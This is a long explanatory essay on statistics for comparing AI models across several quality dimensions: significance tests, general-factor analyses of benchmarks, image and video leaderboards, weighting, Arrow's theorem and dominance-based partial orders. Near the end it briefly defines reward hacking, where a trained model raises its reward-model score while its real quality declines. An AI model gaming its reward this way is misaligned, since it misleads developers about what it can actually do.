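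Holm's method, which Mannering and colleagues used, is less wasteful than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.)

Showing that a model is stronger on one dimension than on another takes even more data. Suppose X wins 55% of votes on alignment and 50% on coherence. To show that its lead depends on the dimension, a researcher has to test the difference between the two win rates, which contains the random error of both. With independent votes, this takes about 1,570 votes on each dimension, or 3,140 in total, four times as many as it takes to show that X is ahead on alignment.

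## Do models differ in many ways or mostly in one?

Separate scores require many more votes than a single score, and the extra votes are wasted if models that do well on one dimension do well on all of them. Test results for language models suggest that this is often nearly true. Newer and larger models tend to be better at mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A single underlying quantity, which statisticians call a general factor, therefore accounts for much of the variation in many scores.

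### Finding the main direction

Suppose two developers, M and N, each release an image model every two years. M's models are always a little better at alignment and N's at coherence.

| Model | Year | Alignment | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2022 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| N1 | 2022 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| M2 | 2024 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| N2 | 2024 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| M3 | 2026 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
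| N3 | 2026 | 75 | 85 | 80 |

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which such scores vary most. On a graph with alignment on the horizontal axis and coherence on the vertical axis, each model is a point, and the first line runs through the middle of the points in the direction where they spread out most. A model's position along this line is its first component, and its position along a second line, at right angles to the first, is its second component. With more than two dimensions, the analysis adds more lines, each at right angles to all the earlier ones and capturing as much of the remaining spread as possible.

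Here the first line runs diagonally upwards, from the 2022 models to the 2026 ones. Write $a$ for alignment and $c$ for coherence. The two components are

$$\frac{a+c}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a-c}{\sqrt2}.$$

Across the six models, the first component has a variance of 1,200 and the second has a variance of 50, so the first accounts for 96% of the total (1,200/1,250). The correlation between alignment and coherence is 0.92. The six models' averages are enough to predict all 12 scores to within five points.

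### Epoch AI's single index

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, applies this method to real test results for language models and reports that the first component explained about half of the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most to this component all had positive weights, from 0.19 for very hard mathematics to 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, so a model that scores high on the component tends to do well on all of them.

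Many models lacked scores on some tests. Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models, which assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on the others. This may have made the first component look stronger than it is.

The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same size would produce. Its largest positive weights were on tests where a model carries out long tasks, such as operating a computer, and its negative weights were on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the paper's title uses the word "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

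Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. (A methods note on the same page reverses the two figures, apparently by mistake.) Models' rankings in coding therefore predict their rankings in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test would.

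This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as a logistic curve:

$$\text{expected score}=\sigma\big(s_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $s_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares each model with benchmarks instead of with other models. As with Elo ratings, the absolute level is arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

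The curve allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, including models released years apart, and Epoch AI requires only four benchmark results per model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low index despite being very good in its own field, so it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with an index of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall index of 160.

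The index leaves out preference votes because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, and Elo ratings are unbounded. It is evidence that one number can summarize many test scores, but not that the number would match people's preferences.

### One factor or three?

Other studies of language models have found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one factor explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in cognitive test scores.

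*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next words of a text). But the three factors were correlated with one another and with model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The correlations with size were 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. These figures are enough to calculate how strongly two factors $x$ and $y$ would be correlated among models of the same size $z$:

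$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

| Factors | Correlation | Correlation at equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Most of what the three factors share is therefore related to size. The sample of about 30 models was too small to distinguish any of the figures in the last column from zero.

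The one-factor and three-factor results are more compatible than they look, because an analyst can describe correlated factors as separate abilities or add a general factor above them that explains the correlation. The studies also used different tests and models, and a separate factor for next-word prediction can appear only in a study that tests it.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often little more than a proxy for model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence test scores. Without a dominant factor, it predicted scores on new tests better than a principal-components approach that ignores measurement error.

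A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index gives each model scores for four abilities instead of one. These roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicted missing scores much better than a single index did. However, it included human test-takers, who find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, so some of the improvement may come from differences between people and AI models. The data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, such as new releases usually improving on old ones, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities.

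### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) had enough data to compare one-factor and many-factor explanations directly. It used the answers that more than 4,000 open language models gave to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran six benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, following instructions and two kinds of reasoning.

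They tested six possible structures. The simplest has one general factor, and another has a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark. The structure they preferred, called a bifactor model, combines the two. It describes model $i$'s tendency to answer question $j$ correctly as

$$y_{ij}=\lambda_j g_i+\mu_j s_{i,k(j)}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The general factor $g_i$ influences every answer. The specific factor $s_{i,k(j)}$ influences only answers on $k(j)$, the benchmark that contains question $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. The weights $\lambda_j$ and $\mu_j$ set how much the question depends on each factor. The factors are uncorrelated by design, so a specific factor represents how much better or worse a model does on a benchmark than its general ability predicts.

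Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of questions and fitted all six structures. In the next table, fit is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a structure that explains the correlations between questions no better than assuming there are none. The third column gives the fit after the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks. The last column gives the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, when neither answer was used to fit it.

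| Structure | Fit | Fit with questions shuffled | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.34 | 0.11 | 90% |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 87% |
| Benchmark abilities that depend on a general factor | 0.80 | 0.78 | 89% |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 68% |
| General factor plus specific factors (bifactor) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 91% |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 72% |

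Most of the improvement in fit comes from a single general factor. A model that treats abilities as unrelated has a fit of 0.34, a model with one general factor has 0.76, and the bifactor model, which adds specific factors, has only 0.84. Nearly half of that last gain remains when the questions are shuffled, so that part must come from the bifactor model's greater flexibility and not from real differences between the benchmarks. The most flexible structure fits best but predicts new answers badly, so the researchers preferred the simpler bifactor model. None of the six structures reaches 0.95, the usual threshold for a good fit.

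The specific factors still contain useful information. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor but almost no change in the instruction-following factor. Training a model to follow instructions was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the instruction-following factor and a fall of 1.03 in the factor for reasoning about long stories, although the fall was much less stable across samples of questions. These are associations among models that people chose to submit, so they don't prove that the training caused the changes.

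The researchers also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has tested whether the same happens with language models.

### Years of progress and close rivals

In the six-model example, the first component explained 96% of the variance because the models covered four years of progress. A buyer in 2026 would compare only M3 and N3. Both average 80, so the first component from the full table can't distinguish them, and the choice depends entirely on the second. Each model's scores on the two dimensions still differ by ten points, as in 2022, but this specialization matters more now because the difference in overall level is gone.

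More generally, let $V_g$ be the variance of the models' averages and $V_d$ the variance of their specialization (half the difference between alignment and coherence). If the two are unrelated, the share of variance that comes from overall level is

$$\frac{V_g}{V_g+V_d},$$

and the correlation between the two dimensions is $(V_g-V_d)/(V_g+V_d)$. With the specialization fixed at a standard deviation of five points, as in the example, the results are:

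| Standard deviation of the averages | Share from overall level | Correlation between alignment and coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5 points (all six models) | 96% | 0.92 |
| 10 points | 80% | 0.60 |
| 5 points | 50% | 0 |
| 2 points | 14% | −0.72 |

The same two dimensions can therefore look almost identical or sharply opposed, depending on which models a study includes.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations between its benchmarks can depend on which models each one covers. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

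Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 language models on five benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted the scores predicted from each model's release date and repeated the analysis, the share fell to 77%. Progress over time was therefore part of the general factor, but models that did unusually well for their date on one benchmark still tended to do well on the others.

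Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since 2024, as developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. This is weak evidence, because the later group has only four models. With random numbers for four models on four tests, the first component's share would be about 60%.

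The paper's evidence that models specialize beyond the general factor has a similar problem. After removing the first component, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations between the five benchmarks, with an average of −0.24. But the benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above expectation on some tests must be below it on others, and this alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and simple arithmetic problems correlated with programming (0.53).

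When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by the general factor alone, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%. Specific strengths explain only part of the change, because the new ranking also adjusted for who had submitted each model and how they had trained it. A single score was reliable enough to identify the top 10% of models, but it was a poor guide to which of those was best, which is what a buyer usually has to decide.

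### Deep or contingent?

A general factor describes how scores vary together but doesn't explain why. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores rise together there only because customers want models that do everything and developers can afford to work on all the abilities at once.

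Principal component analysis can't distinguish one improvement that raises several scores from separate improvements to the same model, because both produce the same correlations. In the six-model example, M's developer may have found one improvement that helped both alignment and coherence, or may have assigned a separate team to each.

The difference matters for predicting how the next model will perform. In a deep world, a high overall score is good evidence that a model will also do well on an untested task. It is weaker evidence in a contingent world, because the developer may not have worked on that task, and the correlation could disappear if developers started to specialize.

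Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on programming and long practical tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, although that training could also improve other skills. A better test would check whether the general factor predicts results on a task unlike anything in the models' training. This is hard to do when developers don't disclose their training data.

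### Image and video models

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a factor analysis of image models. It tests prompt alignment with 600 prompts in English and Chinese. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks whether each image meets each requirement in its prompt. The results cover 27 detailed dimensions, including colour, hand actions, negation and written text.

The dimensions were closely related. The average rank correlation between two dimensions was 0.91, and a model's mean score on 26 dimensions explained about 90% of the variance in the remaining one. But that mean explained only 57% of the variance for written text and 39% for negation (leaving out something the prompt excludes).

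These models ranged from very weak to nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues also measured how much scores varied among the ten best of the 35 models with full records.

| Dimension | Standard deviation, all 35 models | Standard deviation, best ten |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 16.3 | 1.5 |
| Style | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Attributes such as colour and number | 16.2 | 2.7 |
| Grammar, including negation | 13.2 | 8.1 |
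| Logical reasoning | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| Written text | 30.7 | 19.9 |

Differences in style and world knowledge nearly disappeared, partly because the best models had little room left to improve, but differences in written text remained large. On short Chinese prompts, for example, Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev had nearly equal overall scores (81.7 and 81.4), but Z-Image scored 80 for written text and FLUX.2-dev only 39. FLUX.2-dev led on logical reasoning, 68 to 55. The gap in written text would matter a lot to someone designing Chinese posters, despite the similar overall scores.

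*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) also found that models differed most in the accuracy of written text. A large variance alone doesn't make a dimension separate, because its scores can still rise and fall with all the others. Wang and colleagues' results are more useful here because they show that overall performance predicts the text scores rather poorly.

All 27 dimensions are parts of prompt alignment, so the analysis can't show whether alignment, coherence and beauty are correlated. The judge also assessed every requirement for an image in a single query, which could have caused a halo effect. However, it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 86% of a sample of 1,200 decisions, and the judge and the annotators ranked ten models in almost the same order.

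For video, *WorldModelBench* (2025) compared its win rates (how often one model beat another) with those of VBench. The correlation was 0.69 for the quality of individual frames, but only 0.28 between VBench's overall results and WorldModelBench's scores for obeying the laws of physics. Making video look good and making it physically plausible may therefore be separate abilities, though noisy scores on either benchmark would also lower the correlation.

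None of these studies is a factor analysis of human ratings, and apparently nobody has published one that covers many image or video models. Rapidata's 2024 test has human scores for preference, coherence and alignment, but only for four models. The first component of those scores explains about 81% of the variance, but random numbers for four models on three questions would give well over half. The correlation between preference and coherence is 0.90, but it falls to −0.95 without Flux.1, which scored highest on all three. The three remaining models are too few to establish a trade-off, and the gaps between them were small, but the reversal shows how much one strong model can contribute to an apparent general factor. A proper test would need dozens of models of similar strength, with different people judging each dimension.

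## How can separate scores be combined for a decision?

Closely matched models often have different strengths, so none may be best at everything, but a buyer still has to pick one. Most ways of choosing require judging how much of one quality is worth giving up for another, and the rest leave some models unranked.

### Ruling out dominated models

Dominance is the rule that requires the fewest assumptions. Model A dominates model B if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A buyer who prefers higher scores on every dimension then has no reason to choose B, unless B is better in some way the benchmark doesn't measure, such as price.

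In the 2024 test by Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen for Rapidata, Flux.1 dominates the other three models, so it ranks first under any set of positive weights. If Flux.1 is too expensive, dominance can't decide among the rest, because DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion rank in that order on preference and alignment and in the reverse order on coherence.

A buyer can also treat cost as a dimension. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, where language models compete in ten games, including chess and poker. The paper combines the results into one strength rating but keeps cost separate. A model is on the paper's "Pareto frontier" if no other model is both cheaper and stronger. A buyer who cares only about strength and cost can ignore every model off the frontier, but still has to decide how much to pay for extra strength.

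### Choosing the weights

Weights settle what dominance leaves open. Write $w_p$, $w_c$ and $w_a$ for the weights on preference, coherence and alignment. In Rapidata's table, Stable Diffusion leads DALL-E 3 by 1.17 points on coherence and trails it by 2.18 on preference and 5.36 on alignment, so it has the higher weighted average when

$$1.17\,w_c>2.18\,w_p+5.36\,w_a.$$

The next table shows how much of the weight coherence needs to reverse each pair when only one other dimension counts.

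| Change in the order | Coherence against alignment | Coherence against preference |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney passes DALL-E 3 | 84% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion passes DALL-E 3 | 82% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion passes Midjourney | 81% | 73% |

For a buyer who cares about preference and coherence, DALL-E 3 is the best alternative to Flux.1 if coherence gets less than 30% of the weight. Midjourney is best between 30% and 73%, and Stable Diffusion is best above that. For a buyer who cares about alignment and coherence, DALL-E 3 remains the best alternative until coherence gets 82% of the weight. This second buyer doesn't need precise weights, because few people who care about alignment would give it less than a fifth of the weight.

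The 30% figure is much less reliable because it comes from gaps of 0.19 points on preference and 0.45 on coherence. Both gaps correspond to win rates within one percentage point of 50%, and with only 282 prompts, either could be due to chance. If the true preference gap were zero, Midjourney would pass DALL-E 3 with any positive weight on coherence.

Including both preference and coherence in a weighted score also counts some faults twice. A rater who dislikes an image of a cat with two tails can vote against it on both questions, so coherence has more influence than its stated weight.

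### What the average assumes

Averaging these scores is questionable because they are Bradley-Terry strengths, and only the ratios between strengths are meaningful. The scores on each question always add up to 100, so the difference between two models' scores depends on which other models are in the table.

Suppose a fifth model joins and gets 90 of the 100 points for alignment and an average 20 points for coherence. Even if the old models keep the same odds against one another, their alignment scores shrink to a tenth and their coherence scores to four-fifths. Stable Diffusion's deficit to DALL-E 3 on alignment falls from 5.36 points to 0.54, and its lead on coherence falls from 1.17 to 0.94. Stable Diffusion now passes DALL-E 3 when coherence has 36% of the weight, down from 82%.

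Logarithms avoid this problem, because multiplying two strengths by the same factor doesn't change the difference between their logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, the original result is

$$\frac{\ln(26.76/21.40)}{\ln(26.76/21.40)+\ln(24.09/22.92)}=\frac{0.2235}{0.2235+0.0498}=0.82.$$

The logarithmic average gives the same 82% threshold as the raw average, and the other five thresholds move by less than two percentage points. The changes are small because the 2024 scores all lie between 21 and 30, and a logarithm is almost a straight line over such a short range. With the fifth model included, the raw average gives 36%, while the logarithmic average still gives 82%.

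Averaging the logarithms of scores ranks models in the same order as a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. Plomecka and colleagues use a geometric mean to combine costs across games. A model that costs twice the average in one game and half the average in another gets an index of 1, whereas an ordinary mean would give 1.25.

Even on the logarithmic scale, the buyer has to assume how much a lead matters. An Elo gap measures how consistently raters choose one output over another, not how important the difference is. For example, nearly all raters may prefer slightly warmer colours while only 60% notice a misspelled brand name, but the brand's owner will care far more about the misspelling.

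### Letting the user set the weights

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) scores language models on performance (such as accuracy), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combines these into a single number, the Dynascore. Each visitor to its leaderboard can set the weights with sliders, and the ranking updates immediately.

Gigabytes and percentages need a common unit first. The researchers sort the $n$ models by performance $P$ and look at each pair of neighbours. For a metric $M$, they calculate how much $M$ changes for each point of performance, and average the results:

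$$r_M=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M_i-M_{i+1}}{P_i-P_{i+1}}\right|.$$

Dividing $M$ by this exchange rate converts it into points of performance. The Dynascore is the weighted average of the converted values. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest equally.

The exchange rate can depend heavily on a single pair of models. In the results for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), RoBERTa and T5 differed by only 0.54 points on performance, but T5 used 4.92 more gigabytes of memory. That pair's rate is 9.1 gigabytes per point, and including it raises the average from 1.1 to about 2.4 across all six pairs. Each gigabyte saved is then worth 0.4 points of performance instead of 0.9. The rate also depends on which models developers happened to submit, so it is weak evidence of what users would trade. Ma and colleagues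 present it as a starting point for users to adjust.

Adjusting the weights can greatly change the models' ranking. FastText, a small and fast model, ranked last of seven for sentiment analysis under the default weights. When the researchers split the weight between accuracy, speed and memory, it rose to third, ahead of T5, which uses a lot of memory.

The default ranking also shows how a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another in an average. FastText ranked below a baseline that always gives the most common answer, although FastText scored 53 for performance and the baseline only 36. The baseline scored 100 for both robustness and fairness because typing errors and changed names can't affect its answer.

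Switching to another common unit, such as the z-score, doesn't remove the problem. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average. In hate speech detection, averaging z-scores ranked the same constant answer (0.24) above DeBERTa (0.23), the most accurate model, while the Dynascore ranked DeBERTa first.

### Sixteen scores made into one

Researchers can collect detailed scores and still publish a single ranking. *WorldJen*, a video benchmark from May 2026, scores six models on 16 dimensions covering motion, physics, prompt alignment and appearance. For each of 50 prompts, a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answers ten questions per dimension with a score from 1 to 5, skipping dimensions that don't apply.

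The benchmark then averages each video's scores across all 16 dimensions. For each pair of models, the one with the higher average on a prompt wins that prompt, which gives 50 contests for each of the 15 pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the wins into one rating per model. The table shows these ratings beside the scores on five of the dimensions.

| Model | Rating | Steady subject | Steady scene | Physical mechanics | Human fidelity | Following the prompt |
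|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1652 | 4.59 | 4.82 | 3.45 | 4.15 | 4.53 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 1628 | 4.59 | 4.73 | 3.12 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 1509 | 4.23 | 4.34 | 3.09 | 3.71 | 4.32 |
| LTX-2 | 1504 | 4.12 | 4.65 | 3.08 | 3.81 | 4.05 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 1433 | 4.52 | 4.61 | 2.73 | 3.61 | 3.90 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1274 | 3.94 | 4.53 | 2.97 | 2.94 | 4.02 |

Wan v2.2 and LTX-2 are five points apart in the final ranking, but Wan follows prompts better and LTX-2 keeps scenes steadier. Hunyuan ranks fifth, but it keeps a subject's appearance consistent almost as well as the leaders do, which may be what an animator with a recurring character needs most.

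The rating also doesn't reflect the size of each win, since outscoring another model by a hundredth of a point on a prompt counts as much as outscoring it by a whole point. LTX-2 has a higher average score than Wan v2.2 (4.10 to 4.07) but a lower rating.

Across all 16 dimensions, one model dominates another in only five of the 15 pairs. Those five pairs rule out only Hunyuan and the smaller Wan model, so a buyer would still have four to choose from. With so many dimensions, however, a model can avoid being ruled out by having a tiny lead on just one, which may be due to chance. If gaps below 0.1 points count as ties, only Veo and Kling remain. Kling leads Veo by 0.23 on smooth motion, and no other model leads Veo by more than 0.1 on any dimension.

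Equal weights aren't neutral, because a quality's total weight depends on how many dimensions the researchers split it into. Three of the 16 dimensions concern following the prompt, so prompt-following gets 19% of the weight. Splitting colour harmony into two dimensions would nearly double its influence, even if people cared no more about colour than before.

The researchers also estimated weights from human votes on the same videos. Following the prompt got the largest weight, 26%, and five dimensions, including human fidelity, got zero. They warn against reading much into the individual weights, because a dimension can get zero if others already provide the same information. They also call human fidelity the dimension of "highest practical relevance for commercial video applications", so these weights wouldn't suit a company making adverts with actors.

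An advantage of the single rating is that it ranks the models consistently. The equal weights, the estimated weights and the human votes all put the six models in the same order. The order also stayed the same when Claude Sonnet replaced Gemini as judge on 20 prompts, although the two judges' rankings for composition were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.03). Averaging reduces the effect of such disagreements. For someone who needs a good all-round model, these data support choosing Veo more strongly than they support any claim about one dimension.

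### Thresholds and priorities

When a fault is so serious that no other quality makes up for it, a buyer can set a minimum score on that dimension and choose the remaining model that does best on another. For search systems, *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) suggests limiting cost or delay and ranking the eligible systems by accuracy, or setting a minimum accuracy and ranking by cost. The paper also points out that only weights can give a complete ranking, because a threshold leaves the excluded systems unranked.

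The result depends on how high the minimum is set. If Flux.1 is excluded, a buyer who wants the most coherent model in Rapidata's table gets Stable Diffusion with a minimum alignment score of 21, Midjourney with 24, and DALL-E 3 with 25. These minimums also have no practical meaning, because the scores are relative. Minimums make more sense for absolute measures, such as the share of labels that a model spells correctly.

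The designers in the study by Hopkins and colleagues seem to have combined a threshold with a loose order of priority. Their comments suggest that they first ruled out unusable outputs, then ranked the rest by prompt adherence and used visual appeal to settle close contests. This fits their results for refining advert images, where Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image almost tied on adherence and the more attractive Seedream came first more often.

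Choosing the model with the higher adherence score, or the more attractive one when those scores are close, can fail to produce a winner if a buyer compares models in pairs. Suppose three usable models, A, B and C, score 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6 on adherence, and a gap below 0.3 counts as close. If C is the most attractive and A the least, B beats A and C beats B on appeal, but A beats C on adherence. The buyer can avoid this by comparing every model with the one that has the highest adherence score. Only A and B are within 0.3 of that score, and B is more attractive, so the buyer chooses B.

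### Arrow's theorem

Scores on different dimensions are hard to compare, and methods that use only the rankings avoid this problem. However, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has a serious drawback. Arrow was writing about people who rank policies or candidates, but his proof also applies when models are ranked on several dimensions.

Suppose that there are at least three models and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, and that each dimension ranks all the models, perhaps with ties. Then no rule for turning these rankings into an overall one meets all five of the following conditions:

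- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete ranking without cycles, though it may have ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every dimension ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each dimension orders A and B.
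- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single dimension such that, whenever it ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does the same.

Familiar methods each break one of these conditions. Majority voting among the dimensions can produce cycles. Adding up ranks breaks independence. In Rapidata's table, DALL-E 3 ranks 2, 4 and 2, which total 8, and Midjourney ranks 3, 3 and 3, which total 9, so DALL-E 3 is ahead. If two more models ranked between them on coherence and last on everything else, DALL-E 3 would drop to sixth on coherence and its total would rise to 10, putting it behind Midjourney.

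Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both problems in real results. They used HELM, a suite that records several metrics for each test, and its version of MMLU, a 57-subject exam for language models. They searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found majority cycles in 51 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of 16 models, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

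A strict order of priority meets every condition except the last, because the top dimension decides unless it is tied. That makes the top dimension a dictator, which would be objectionable in a vote among citizens, but a buyer may have good reasons to let one criterion decide.

The theorem matters most to the operator of a leaderboard, who fixes a rule before knowing which models it will rank. Even then, the combinations of rankings that cause the problem may never occur. Gordienko and colleagues therefore drop the first condition and look for patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. One such pattern is single-peakedness, where the models can be placed on a line so that each dimension's scores fall in either direction from its top model. DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion fit on a line in that order, since preference and alignment fall from left to right and coherence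 falls from right to left. With an odd number of dimensions, majority voting then produces no cycles.

In the researchers' main test, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But four of the six metrics were near-identical measures of accuracy, so they were bound to agree. With one measure each of accuracy, speed and length, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases. When there is no consistent ranking, the researchers recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose from that group according to the buyer's priorities.

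Using scores that are comparable across dimensions also avoids Arrow's impossibility result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow allowed only rankings as input because he held that one person's strength of feeling can't meaningfully be added to another's. A weighted sum of fixed scores gives a complete ranking, respects unanimity, needs no dictator, and keeps existing models in the same order when another is added. This is consistent with the theorem because the sum also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. The economist Amartya Sen defended using such information in decisions about welfare, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

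Arrow's objection is weaker for a single buyer, who has to compare their own priorities rather than two people's feelings. The buyer can say how many misspelled labels they would accept for a more attractive picture. But putting every score on the same 1-to-5 scale doesn't make the scores comparable. WorldJen's six models all score between 4.59 and 4.86 for colour harmony and between 2.73 and 3.45 for physical mechanics, and a tenth of a point isn't necessarily worth the same on both.

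### Leaving some pairs unranked

A buyer who can't justify an exchange rate between scores can accept an incomplete ranking, called a partial order. Simple dominance between average scores gives one. The statistician Christoph Jansen and colleagues developed a more careful version called generalized stochastic dominance. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) applies it to programs that sort data into categories.

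The method considers every way of valuing the outputs that is consistent with the scores. A valuation $u$ must never give a lower value to an output that is at least as good on every dimension. Where the size of a difference is meaningful, as with seconds or gigabytes, it must respect that too. Model A then ranks at least as high as B only if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(A)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u(B)]\quad\text{for every allowed }u,$$

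where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. If some valuations favour A and others favour B, the pair stays unranked.

Suppose a rater gives model A 3 out of 5 on each of two prompts, and gives model B 1 on the first and 5 on the second. Their averages are equal, but the rater's numbers may show only which outputs are better, not by how much. A buyer who needs every output to be acceptable will prefer A, and one who needs a single excellent output will prefer B. The method therefore leaves the models unranked, whereas comparing their averages would make them tie.

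In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare human writing with five ways of choosing the next word in a language model's output. They took 50 text openings, each with one human continuation and five by the model Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of the researchers rated each continuation from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and software supplied a third score.

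None of the five methods dominated the human writing, a result that was statistically significant at the 5% level. It would still hold if one of the 50 prompts came from an unrepresentative source, but not if two did. The result shows that the human texts are worth considering as an option, but not that they were better than the model's.

The researchers didn't have to weight the three scores against one another, but the software's score already combined coherence, diversity and predictability. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (2024) introduced that combined score, along with rankings that allow unranked pairs. A buyer who disagrees with how the score balances the three qualities would have to enter them into the comparison separately, which would probably leave more pairs unranked.

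## What happens when developers train towards the scores?

A buyer combines scores once, to choose a model. A developer can do it millions of times, because the same kind of score can steer a model's training. The usual method starts with pairs of outputs and a record of which one people chose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give the standard formula: the developer trains a reward model $r$ to make

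$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

as small as possible on average. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a strength for each output instead of each generative model. The developer then trains the generative model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the scores go up while quality gets worse by a more reliable standard, researchers call it reward hacking.

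### Why cheap traits rise first

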